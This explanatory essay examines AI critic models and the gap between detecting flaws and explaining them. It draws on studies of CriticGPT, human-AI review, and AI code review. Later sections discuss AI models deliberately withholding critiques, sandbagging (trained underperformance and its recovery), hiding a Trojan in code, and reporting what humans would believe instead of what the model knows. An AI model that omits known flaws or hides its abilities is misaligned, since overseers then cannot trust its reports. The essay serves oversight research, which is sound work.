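Telling a model that an answer contains a flaw gives it a reason to keep looking, but also pressure to name something. If the answer is sound, any serious flaw it reports will be false. This problem didn't arise in *Tampered ML* because exactly one proposal in each pair had a planted flaw, so it was always true to tell a model that a flaw existed. In ordinary use, an overseer doesn't know which answers are flawed.

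The invented numbers below illustrate how much this matters. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are flawed. A critic could be asked an open question about each answer, told to name the flaw in each one, or told to name the flaw only in answers that a discriminator has flagged.

| Prompt | Critiques written | Real flaws named | False critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is there a flaw, and if so what is it?" | 12 | 8 | 4 |
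| "Name the flaw", for all 100 answers | 100 | 14 | 86 |
| "Name the flaw", for 26 flagged answers | 26 | 13 | 13 |

The second prompt brings out six more real flaws than the first, but a reader has to read 100 critiques to find them. All 80 sound answers receive a false critique, and so do six flawed answers where the critic names the wrong thing. The third row assumes that the discriminator flags 18 of the flawed answers and eight of the sound ones. Filtering by those flags keeps most of the extra flaws and removes most of the false critiques.

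The critiqueability score from the 2022 study could do this flagging, but the approach works only as well as the discriminator. It can't find flaws in answers the discriminator passes, and it gives critics a lot of practice at explaining wrong verdicts.

Even the milder instruction that Dong added for the code reviewer, which helped it flag more defective functions, may also have made it flag more correct ones. That instruction only directed the reviewer to a place to look, without stating that a flaw was there, so a stronger one might well produce more false alarms.

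Models differ in how readily they criticize a question unasked. Li and colleagues gave seven models 639 of their flawed questions and the original, sound versions, again without hinting that any were flawed. Qwen3-VL-235B pointed out 58.8% of the flaws but also objected to 18.8% of the sound questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out only 39.6% of the flaws but objected to only 1.6% of the sound questions.

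Half of the questions in this test were flawed, which makes the more critical model look better than it would if flaws were rarer. If only one question in 20 were flawed and these rates stayed the same, about 14% of Qwen's objections would be justified, compared with 57% of Claude's. Any prompt that makes a model more willing to report flaws should be tested the same way, on sound answers as well as flawed ones and at a realistic rate of flaws.

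## Whether better critiques help people judge

An overseer benefits from a critique only if they can tell that it is true. A critic may name the real flaw in an answer and still not help, because the overseer doesn't understand the objection or takes it for a nitpick. A false critique does harm if the overseer believes it, because they then give a sound answer a bad rating.

Suppose a critic makes ten complaints about a set of answers, six true and four false. If a reader accepts them all, 60% of the accepted complaints are true. If a more sceptical reader accepts half of each kind, three true and two false, the share is still 60%, and the reader misses more flaws. A reader improves on the critic's precision only by accepting true complaints at a higher rate than false ones.

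Judging whether a critique is correct can take expert knowledge. One of CriticGPT's samples is a critique of code that encrypts a message. Its comments include an objection that the program imports its library under a name that an older, insecure library also uses, and a warning that the program throws away a tag that would show whether anyone had altered the message. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the critic's comments on this program is false, but they don't say which. A reader would have to know the libraries to work it out.

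### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran the first large test of whether their critic helped people. Labelers read a question and a summary, then wrote as many different critiques of the summary as they could. In one condition they worked alone, and in the other they also saw up to eight model critiques, sorted by helpfulness score, which they could copy into their own list with one click and edit.

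Each question had three summaries, one by the model and two by a labeler, one honest and one deliberately flawed. Six other labelers each reviewed one summary in one condition, so nobody saw the same text twice. The researchers used longer texts than those in the critic's training data because they wanted a larger effect to measure.

With the model's critiques to help them, labelers found about 50% more flaws. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labelers also found more major and critical ones. Most of the critiques they submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied. The help did not noticeably slow them down, apart from the time it took to write more critiques.

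An earlier version of the experiment varied the number of model critiques:

| Model critiques shown | Flaws found per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| 8 | 1.31 | 6.26 |

Labelers also became harsher when they had help. On the model's own summaries, they found at least one flaw 54% of the time without help and 78% of the time with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The help may have corrected ratings that were too generous, but it may also have led labelers to accept unfair complaints.

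The deliberately flawed summaries helped separate these possibilities. The person who had planted each flaw checked whether other labelers had found it. They found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with help, each with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The paper describes this as a 50% improvement, though the figures imply an improvement of about two thirds.

The same people judged whether the other critiques were valid. They accepted 73% of those written without help and 71% of those written with it, so labelers were about as accurate with the model's critiques as without them. But labelers wrote more critiques with help, so the number of invalid ones rose too. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39 if the percentages apply to all the critiques together.

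Even with the critic's help, labelers missed the planted flaw more than half the time. Sometimes the critic may not have named the flaw, and sometimes the labeler may have passed over a critique that did. Closing the detection–critique gap could fix only the cases where the critic didn't name it.

The researchers also tried to make critiques quicker to check by adding quotations from the text that labelers could jump to. This saved a little under a minute per summary, but labelers did not find more flaws. Highlighting wording that the critique shared with the text saved almost as much time.

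The critic had learned from critiques by the same group of labelers, so Saunders and colleagues describe it as a way of making those labelers more careful at their usual task. The experiment doesn't test whether people could recognise a flaw that none of them would have found alone, which is the harder problem for oversight.

### Programmers working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues paired individual contractors with CriticGPT and tested these teams on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code. Each contractor started with CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit or delete its comments, or add new ones. Contractors often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and added new ones less often.

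People working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, but no more comprehensive than those CriticGPT wrote by itself. Their critiques contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

Tuning the critic's search can also reduce false comments, but the critic then misses more real problems. The teams achieved a better trade-off between false comments and missed problems than any search setting did, so the contractors must have recognised and removed some of the false comments without removing too many true ones.

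Other contractors, who did not know where each critique came from, preferred the teams' critiques to those of people alone in 60.4% of comparisons. They preferred critiques from CriticGPT alone about as often, in 62.8% of comparisons. So the improvement in accuracy did not make the teams' critiques clearly more popular than CriticGPT's.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

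The 18-point difference combines two effects. The critic selected answers that were more likely to be flawed, and its critiques helped reviewers see the flaws. Asking people to review the selected answers without the critiques would separate the two effects. If those reviewers gave poor ratings to 15% of the answers, for example, selection would account for nine points and the critiques for the other nine. A discriminator could select answers without explaining anything, so only the critiques' share would show the value of an explanation.

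In the other 76% of cases, the reviewer did not find a problem that serious. Some of those critiques were probably false and others trivial. Reviewers could also have accepted some false critiques among the 24%, since nobody knew in advance which of these answers were flawed.

McAleese and colleagues had to assume that people who catch more bugs will give ratings that train better models. They considered this too expensive to test, since it would require collecting ratings with and without critiques, training a model on each set and comparing the results. They also warn that critics could replace some human biases with new ones. If many raters accept the same kind of false complaint, a model trained on their ratings will learn to avoid something that isn't a flaw.

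### Choosing the better of two answers

Finding more flaws does not always help people choose between answers. Saunders and colleagues first tried their critic on this task, using the combined judgement of five unaided people as the standard. Critiques written by humans made a sixth person's choices significantly more accurate. The model's critiques sped up comparisons, but they improved accuracy so little that the difference could have been noise. The researchers abandoned the experiment because detecting an effect would have required too much labeling.

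The human critiques helped, which suggests that readers can make use of a good critique and that the model's critiques were not good enough. The standard may also have hidden some of the benefit, because it counted readers as wrong if a critique alerted them to a flaw that most of the five people had missed.

McAleese and colleagues avoided that problem with competition programming, where tests show which program works. They gave contractors two solutions to a problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. They were much less accurate on harder problems. The critiques improved their accuracy slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

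The researchers suspect that unequal computing effort caused this result. They had to sample a very large number of solutions from ChatGPT to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. The critic, an early version without the search, got one attempt at each solution and couldn't spot the bugs. The result is weak evidence about whether people can recognise a good critique of difficult code, since they seldom had one to read. The researchers did not test whether a critic with much more computation would have helped.

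Any serious bug the critic reported in a pair's working solution had to be false, and the contractors could not run the program to check.

In another set of experiments, Wen and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions that were too hard for most of them. Working alone, participants answered 43.8% of the mathematics questions correctly. They got 68.8% right after reading two answers by Qwen2.5-72B, and 70.3% after also reading two of the model's critiques of those answers.

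The critiques therefore added the equivalent of one question in 64, and most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. When both came from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the critiques added two questions in mathematics and five in English reading. Studies that compare people given critiques with people given no help may not separate the effect of the critique from the effect of seeing an answer, because a critique often reveals the answer the critic thinks is right.

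### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

If readers accept explanations without checking them, a more persuasive critic can make their judgements worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. Online participants judged whether sentences from the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web for each sentence, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and given a verdict.

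The assistant was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for an average participant. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better. The researchers tested nine forms of help on these 280 sentences, with different participants for each. The table shows how often participants were right under four conditions, split by whether the assistant's verdict was right.

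| What participants saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing the evidence without the assistant's reasoning or verdicts was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed no sign of reducing accuracy when the assistant was wrong, though the small increase in those cases could be due to chance.

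The fuller explanation helped more when it was right, but it did enough harm when it was wrong to leave no overall benefit. The assistant was right on about 60% of these sentences, so a loss of about 22 points on the rest would cancel a gain of almost 15 points on those. Warnings that the information could be misleading did not prevent the harm.

The assistant argued both for and against sentences, so not all of its explanations were critiques. Still, the experiment suggests that critiques should give readers evidence they can check. A critique that mainly argues for its verdict may persuade readers just as well when the verdict is wrong.

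Jain and colleagues note, however, that the search results may have been correct even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them, which could explain why this form of help did no harm. A fairer test of over-reliance would check each part of an explanation separately.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided participants from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped participants significantly on the difficult sentences. Those who saw the assistant's reasoning, verdicts and confidence did significantly worse than those who worked alone. A weak assistant is less useful to people who are already good at a task, because more of the judgements it might change are correct.

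*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could catch errors planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 51% of the planted false positives and 40% of the planted false negatives, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

Missing an error did not usually change an expert's own rating. The experts revised 21% of their 312 ratings on outputs with planted errors, and the system's error misdirected 17% of those revisions, or about 11 ratings. They revised less often when the system was right, changing 17% of their 960 ratings. This reluctance to revise limits both the harm from false assessments and the benefit of true ones.

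AI judges make similar mistakes. According to *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), models that judge answers to questions about images are more likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible explanation. When ten such judges saw these explanations, telling them to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with giving no such instruction. Having them answer the question first increased it by 13%. The effects varied between models, and nobody has shown that the same instructions would work as well for people.

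*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that AI critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones, in every pairing of models it tested. In at least 89% of the wrong endorsements on a set of grid puzzles, the critic accepted the other model's proposed rule and followed its examples without checking the rule on the remaining grid.

One weak pair of models also rejected many wrong answers by luck. Reviewers judged that it had not done the work needed to justify 30% to 75% of its correct rejections, depending on the format. A person who relied on its verdicts in these cases would have been right but would have learned little from its explanations.

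### Critiques in everyday use

Having a critic review code that people are about to use shows how programmers respond to its comments. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its reviewer's comments, and that more than 80% of the reactions they left were positive. By October 2025, the reviewer was reviewing over 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

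The other 47.3% of comments were not all false alarms, since a programmer may agree with a comment but leave the problem for later. A programmer may also change the code because the reviewer asked, not because the comment was right. OpenAI used human evaluators to measure false alarms separately and found that a model trained for code review made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments than an ordinary GPT-5 model that saw only the proposed change.

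OpenAI wants the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected value is positive:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being correct. A correct comment saves an hour of later work, and an incorrect one wastes 15 minutes. If the comment takes ten minutes to check, its expected value is 36 − 10 − 6 = 20 minutes. If it takes an hour to check, its expected value is −30 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out even though it is probably right. A reviewer that only makes comments with positive expected value will deliberately leave out some flaws it could explain.

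Checking whether a comment is correct can be slow, even for the person who wrote the code. In her talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz, who worked on both CriticGPT and the new reviewer, describes dismissing comments on her own code and realising only after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments also found it hard to tell which were correct when they had not written the code, so their measurements of false alarms may contain mistakes.

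*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex on 341 open-source Python projects. Developers acted on 37,512 of 53,086 comments, or 71%. The study also counted a comment as acted on if a person simply marked the discussion as resolved, so this figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. An earlier study it cites found that 60% to 70% of AI comments went unresolved.

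Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions to learn why developers left comments unresolved. The most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had made the criticized choice on purpose. But only about 7% of unresolved comments got a reply, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are unknown.

The strongest predictor of whether developers acted on a comment was whether it included replacement code. They were less likely to act on long or complex comments, though some real flaws need a long explanation. A ready-made fix may make a criticism easier to understand and check, but it also makes the criticism easier to accept without checking.

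Programmers may also want different help depending on what they already know. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar that compared AI reviews written in advance with an assistant that answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred the advance reviews, but their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They also worried about false alarms.

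OpenAI warns that teams may trust the reviewer too much and treat a review without comments as a guarantee that code is safe, and Trębacz says this has already begun. The company has seen fewer bug fixes to approved code, which suggests that the reviewer has so far prevented more errors than it has encouraged people to overlook. But it did not compare similar teams with and without the reviewer, so other changes may have contributed.

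*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In 5,834 survey responses, participants found the AI reviews helpful and preferred them to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the survey measured opinions, and people can find a review helpful without making a better decision because of it.

A shared critique may also make reviewers' opinions more alike. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one critique and four people, the closer agreement could be chance, and the rated paper had no correct rating to compare with. But if a shared critique does make opinions more alike, having several people check it protects less against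 its mistakes. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing it.

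## What closing the gap, or failing to, would show

If a discriminator still catches flaws that a well-trained critic does not name, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The model relies on patterns it cannot put into words, much as people do when they tell a cat from a dog.
- The discriminator responds to cues that are not flaws, such as a labeler's writing style.
- The training, prompting or sampling was too weak to bring out critiques that the model is able to write.
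- The model could have written the critique under the conditions of the test but left it out.

Better critic training should close a gap caused by weak elicitation, but not one caused by cues such as writing style. If a model leaves out flaws it could easily describe, an overseer has reason to distrust its other critiques too.

### Telling the explanations apart

Extra samples, extra training, planted flaws and measurements of internal activity should give different results depending on what causes the gap. The predictions below are inferences from how each proposed cause would work. Nobody appears to have run all four tests on the same model.

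| Cause of the gap | Many more samples | Training on good critiques | Planted flaws, with author and style held constant | Probes of internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns the model can't put into words | Correct critiques stay rare | Improvement stops early for some kinds of flaw | The gap remains | A probe detects a bad answer but not what is wrong with it |
| Cues that are not flaws | Little effect on the gap | Critiques may improve but don't account for the scores | The discriminator loses its lead | The signal follows the author or style |
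| Weak elicitation | Correct critiques turn up | Critiques improve and the gap shrinks | The gap remains until elicitation improves | A probe can identify the specific flaw |
| The model leaves out what it could explain | Depends on how consistent the omission is | A few examples may produce a large jump | The critic omits some flaws that are no harder than those it names | A probe can identify a flaw that the critique omits |

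Leike described a version of the planted-flaw test in his 2023 interview with Filan. Someone copies an answer and adds a subtle flaw to the copy. A discriminator learns to tell the good versions from the flawed ones, while a critic reviews the flawed ones. Leike would then compare how often the discriminator is right with how often the critique mentions the flaw.

Both versions come from the same answer, so the original author's style can't help the discriminator tell them apart. If it does much worse here than on ordinary answers, it was probably relying on style. But the edit may leave traces of its own. To check for this, the same people can make harmless edits to other answers. If the discriminator flags those just as often, it has learned to detect editing.

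Sampling is most informative when it produces a correct explanation. If it never does, the model may be unable to explain the flaw, may be withholding the explanation, or may need a different prompt.

A probe can test whether a model represents a bug's location as well as its presence. If a simple probe can identify which line of a program contains a bug, but the model's critique doesn't mention that line, the model has much of the information a critique needs, so its judgement probably isn't just a vague impression. If a probe can detect bad programs but can't locate the bug, that better fits the idea that the judgement combines many weak cues, although the probe may be too crude. Researchers have found an internal signal in models that silently correct an inserted error, but detecting that signal doesn't show that the models could explain the error.

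Weak elicitation and deliberate omission are especially hard to tell apart because the model can write the critique in both cases. The pattern of omissions may help distinguish them. A poorly elicited critic should mostly miss obscure flaws, whoever introduced them. A critic that withholds information might describe a bug that a person planted but omit an equally simple one that a copy of itself planted.

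A real gap probably has several causes. In an invented example, a discriminator flags 80 of 100 flawed answers, and a critic names the flaw in 50 of those 80.

| Step | Flaws flagged but not explained |
|---|---|
| Original result | 30 |
| Rewrite all answers in one style, after which the discriminator no longer flags 9 of the 30 | 21 |
| Draw 50 critiques of each answer, which name 8 more flaws | 13 |
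| Train the critic on better examples, which brings out 7 more | 6 |

Only the last six may be flaws that the model cannot or refuses to explain, and even better training might get it to explain some of those. The order of the steps also matters, because the training would have brought out some of the flaws that sampling found.

The published evidence suggests that weak elicitation causes part of the gap, since the gap in the 2022 summarization tests shrank when people read more critiques of each answer. No one has measured how much of the remaining gap came from cues such as writing style.

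After those tests, Leike's team looked for clearer examples of the gap in toy tasks and in a code dataset they had made for the purpose. He reports in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that they struggled to find one. He asks why the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge is so hard to demonstrate in current models if it is a large problem.

One possible answer is that the discriminators were too weak. A discriminator that misses many flaws leaves a small gap even when the critic is mediocre. The later CriticGPT experiment provides some evidence for this, since critics caught many bugs that the largest discriminator had confidently missed. Leike was also writing in 2022, so his team's difficulty is weak evidence about more capable models.

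### Models that might withhold a critique

A model can fail to mention a flaw without intending to deceive. Reasoning models may do this when they describe a problem in their working but omit it from their response. Training or a direct request may be enough to change this habit.

Some researchers worry that a model might deliberately withhold important knowledge. In *Two memos from 2024*, a former OpenAI researcher calls this "strategic omission of pivotal knowledge" and considers it one of the main things to look for when testing models for misaligned behavior. A model could mislead an overseer this way without ever making a false statement.

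*Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs* (Roger, 2025) describes how a model might undermine debate, where AI systems argue for and against a proposal, by pretending that it can't think of an objection to a bad proposal. The same strategy would work for a model asked to write critiques, because a missing critique looks the same whether the model failed to find the flaw or chose not to mention it.

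Roger and his co-authors tested whether training can bring out an ability that a model hides. They first trained models to perform below their ability on several kinds of task, including critiquing code. They then trained the models again to see how much of the ability came back.

A few good demonstrations restored most of the lost performance. Demonstrations from a weaker model raised performance only to around that model's level. Practice in one subject also helped in others. Multiple-choice questions required many more examples, because a correct choice carries less information than a full written solution.

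Reinforcement learning also often worked, even from a poor starting point. It failed when the starting model produced nothing better than random text, because there were no good outputs to reward. Training a critic that never mentions a certain kind of flaw would have the same problem.

These results make training a useful test of whether a model is withholding critiques. If good demonstrations barely improve a critic, it is less likely to have been hiding a large ability. If a few demonstrations improve it a lot, it probably already had the ability, though the improvement alone doesn't show why the model hadn't used it.

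However, the test works only if the demonstrations are good, which rules out flaws that no human can yet explain. The demonstrations should also come from a random selection of the tasks that matter, or a model could hide its ability on just the tasks where it expects no training. The final test should look like the training, so that the model can't behave well in one and badly in the other.

Roger also doubts that his models are similar enough to the ones he worries about. Researchers had used a little extra training to teach them to hide the ability, and that may be easy to reverse. When he and his colleagues trained models from scratch on simpler tasks, restoring the ability took more examples, but not drastically more. A model that decided by its own reasoning when to underperform could be harder to correct. He considers this kind of elicitation easy for models below human level, is less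 sure about models near human level, and advises against relying on it for models far above human level.

### What a closed gap would leave open

Saunders and colleagues set two goals for critics, the more modest being that a model should critique answers at least as well as it writes them. Otherwise it might be able to write an excellent answer but unable to explain why a worse one is worse. Training on people's judgements would then not reliably favor the excellent answer, and could favor answers that only look good.

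Closing the detection–critique gap is the more ambitious goal. A model would meet it if it could explain to people why each of its poor answers is poor. Saunders and colleagues consider this weaker than explaining everything the model knows, but plausibly a "substantial step towards solving technical alignment". People could then recognize a misleading answer from the model's explanation, without having to trust a score.

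An analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve, helps explain the appeal of critiques. If a model learns from human demonstrations, people must be able to solve the problem themselves. If it learns from their ratings, they need only recognise a good answer. With a critic's help, they need only recognise a valid objection to an answer. The analogy assumes that the critic finds an objection whenever there is one, so leaving objections out would undermine the benefit.

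In his interview with Filan, Leike was a little more cautious and called a small gap "somewhat reassuring". He gave the example of a model that hides a Trojan, code that does harm when it runs. Since the model wrote the Trojan, it presumably has the information that the Trojan is there. If tests on similar code had shown a small gap, one could expect another copy of the model to report the Trojan when asked for a critique.

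This reassurance depends on the discriminator. If its training failed to bring out what the model knew about Trojans, the discriminator and the critic might both approve code that contains one, and the gap would be zero even though neither had caught the Trojan.

A measured gap is specific to one critic, one discriminator and one set of answers. If a discriminator detects 40 of 100 flaws and a critic names the same 40, there is no gap, but both miss the other 60. A better discriminator could reopen the gap without any change to the critic. The result is therefore much more useful when reported with the discriminator's accuracy on known flaws.

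Filan raised a different objection, which is that rewarding critiques that sound right to people may teach the critic to write false but convincing ones. People may then use those critiques to judge further answers, and a discriminator may learn from their judgements. The process could settle into a state where the gap looks closed because the discriminator detects things that seem like flaws and the critic explains them persuasively.

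Leike accepted this as a valid concern and proposed ways to measure it. One was to deliberately train a model to be deceptive and see whether the oversight method catches it. Another was to have models plant flaws in answers and let people check the reason each altered answer is worse.

Filan thought planted flaws might help because people may be harder to fool into thinking that a change made something worse than into thinking that something is good. Leike agreed that he should not have called the resulting labels "ground truth". Still, planted flaws should make this kind of false agreement less likely. They don't show whether the critic's other complaints are true, and Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a poor one.

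People may also lack the knowledge to use a correct critique. Leike told Filan that in preliminary experiments, his team had people who did not write code use an AI assistant to find problems in programs. These people "didn't even know how to ask the right questions", and he concluded that people using an assistant need some familiarity with the subject. The gap could therefore close for programmers but remain wide for people who don't code.

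### A security flaw nobody knows about

Critics might also find flaws that no discriminator trained on human labels would detect, such as the undiscovered security vulnerability that Saunders and colleagues imagine.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 programs contain the same vulnerability, and the people who label the programs miss it in all 50. A discriminator trained on these labels may learn to treat the code that causes the vulnerability as safe, and more labels of the same kind would repeat the mistake.

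A critic could succeed because people judge its critiques separately from the programs. It might point to one line and describe an input that lets a stranger read private files. A programmer who had never thought of this could try the input on a test system and see the files appear. People can thus label the critique correctly even though they labeled the programs incorrectly.

The helpfulness score could be trained on such judgements. It only needs to predict well which critiques a person could confirm, so the training data doesn't have to include examples of this vulnerability. The model could then select the critique about the private files from many others. Critique would then exceed detection, and the gap would be negative for a reason that benefits the overseer.

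Once people had confirmed the vulnerability, they could correct the labels on all 50 programs and retrain the discriminator. Detection would then catch up with critique, the reverse of what critic training usually aims for.

But the critic first has to write the critique. A model that imitates human critics is unlikely to write one that no human has thought of, so training probably has to reward the model for pointing out flaws that people can confirm. Saunders and colleagues also accept that a model may detect some vulnerabilities it can't explain. They would prefer correct labels, but these may be impossible to obtain for a flaw nobody has discovered.

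On difficult tasks, researchers may have to improve critiques without knowing how good the discriminator is. Saunders and colleagues suggest studying this problem by having experts label answers to train or test the discriminator, while people with less expertise or time judge the same answers with a critic's help.

If the less expert group reaches the experts' level, the critiques have made up for its missing knowledge. Leike has doubts about experiments of this kind because experts make mistakes too. He says experts disagree about a great deal in alignment research, the field he most wants to supervise.

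### Knowledge that human labels cannot bring out

Saunders and colleagues also warn that the gap "could remain large after much effort using assistance". Their approach relies on a model being able to put a problem into words, and they suggest that cases where it can't may be a core difficulty of alignment. They cite the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which focuses on the risk that ordinary training won't teach a model to report what it knows.

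In Christiano and colleagues' main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Its model predicts what the cameras will show for each possible plan. People look at the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose plans whose videos they like.

Some plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and such a plan might let a thief replace the diamond or fake the picture. To predict the resulting video accurately, the system would need to represent what the thief did somewhere in its calculations.

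To fix this, developers could add a reporter, a part of the model that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They could train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would pass this training.

A direct translator puts the system's own understanding into words, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video.

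| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | No | No | Yes |

Training only on cases like the first two rows can't distinguish the two reporters. If people sometimes mislabel cases, the human simulator even has an advantage, because it copies their mistakes.

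A critic trained on human judgements might likewise learn to name only the flaws a person would notice, even if the model contains information about others.

Christiano and colleagues test possible remedies by looking for a case where each would fail. In one remedy, a person operates the vault and tries to fool other people. Because the operator knows what happened, they can label cases that would mislead an observer. These labels rule out a reporter that only copies an ordinary observer. But a reporter that reasons very well with human concepts could still pass, and it would miss tampering that depends on physics no human understands.

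They also consider having AI assistants teach people the missing science, and assume for the sake of argument that methods such as debate make these assistants honest and capable. Even then, a network might learn to make accurate predictions far more easily than anyone could turn those predictions into explanations. They suggest that a future system that can explain why proteins fold as they do could cost much more to train than one that only predicts how they fold.

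Replacing people's own understanding with the best predictive model might not work either. That model may have no concept corresponding to "diamond", in which case people couldn't easily use it to tell whether the diamond was safe.

These arguments do not show that current models behave like human simulators. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that worked in every case, so they rejected a proposal if they could describe one plausible failure, however unlikely. They were optimistic about finding a solution and thought many approaches remained unexplored. Friedl et al. (2026) later formally defined the problem using causal influence diagrams, which map how an agent's information, decisions and goals affect one another.

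Leike considers a similar case, in which a system predicts the effects of a new drug but can't explain them. People could run trials, but these might miss harm that takes years to appear. He argues that if such problems were widespread, measurements of the detection–critique gap should reveal some of them. He expected other obstacles to alignment to be harder.

The vault example shows a weakness in that argument. A discriminator trained on human labels would approve the faked video because people would label it safe, and a critic that learned from people would find nothing wrong with it either. The measured gap would therefore be zero in the case that worries Christiano and colleagues.

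Planted flaws partly solve this, because whoever plants a flaw knows it is there. The human operator in the vault has the same advantage and the same limit. People can plant only flaws they understand. A model can plant subtler ones, but someone has to confirm they are real.

### Understandable steps or accurate scores

If critiques never match a discriminator, developers will be tempted to train on its scores. One reason for caution is that labels can share human blind spots. Saunders and colleagues also ask what developers should do when the labels are good and the discriminator seems more accurate.

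Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), from a research organisation that was building AI tools for reasoning, distinguishes two ways to supervise a system. One is to supervise outcomes, by adjusting the whole system to improve its final results, and the other is to supervise process, by judging whether each step makes sense. Engineers took the second approach with the James Webb Space Telescope, which they expected to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

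Ought gives two reasons to prefer supervising a system's process over its outcomes. For tasks such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, the outcome comes too late to train on. Where outcomes are available, it may be easier for a capable system to manipulate the measurement than to do the task well. If people understand why each step is there, they depend less on that measurement.

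A critique lets people inspect part of a judgement, so Saunders and colleagues describe closing the gap as making an understandable process competitive with a score trained on outcomes. They worry that developers who rely on scores will turn to convenient substitutes when the real outcome is expensive or slow to observe. Developers would also have little idea how a system that relies on scores would behave on new kinds of task.

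The main objection is that understandable steps reduce performance. Ought concedes that one could "almost always do better" on any single measure by optimizing the whole system at once, although the parts would then no longer have separate meanings. Computer vision and language processing both began with more structured systems, which less structured ones later outperformed.

Leike illustrates the drawback with a program that relies on a certain number being prime. Suppose the model has a reliable "intuition" that the number is prime but can't provide evidence. A critic points out the missing evidence, and the overseer rejects the program. If the number was prime, the overseer has rejected a correct program and may have to use a much slower one. Performance lost for the sake of safety is known as an alignment tax.

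How much the tax matters depends on how the system is used. Leike told Filan that a company selling a chatbot could lose customers if its product were safer but less capable. He thought an AI system for alignment research could tolerate a higher tax because it would not have to compete in a market. That argument is weaker if the researchers are competing with other developers.

The tax can be negative. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on only the final answer, using MATH problems. Feedback on each step led to significantly better performance, even when the researchers judged the models only by their final answers. Leike mentioned this result to Filan but said it was "very unclear" whether the method would stay competitive in the long run.

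DeepSeek's proof verifier is another encouraging case. When its developers added a reward for naming real flaws, it still scored proofs about as accurately as before. But mathematics divides into steps unusually well, and people or models can check many of those steps individually. A judgement about a drug's effects over 20 years may be harder to divide this way.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. Ought describes a business adviser that proposes only actions people approve of after examining the reasons, and uses an opaque predictor to choose between those that look equally good. Code review could work similarly. A programmer would reject code only for flaws they had confirmed, and would use the discriminator's score to choose which of the remaining programs to check again.
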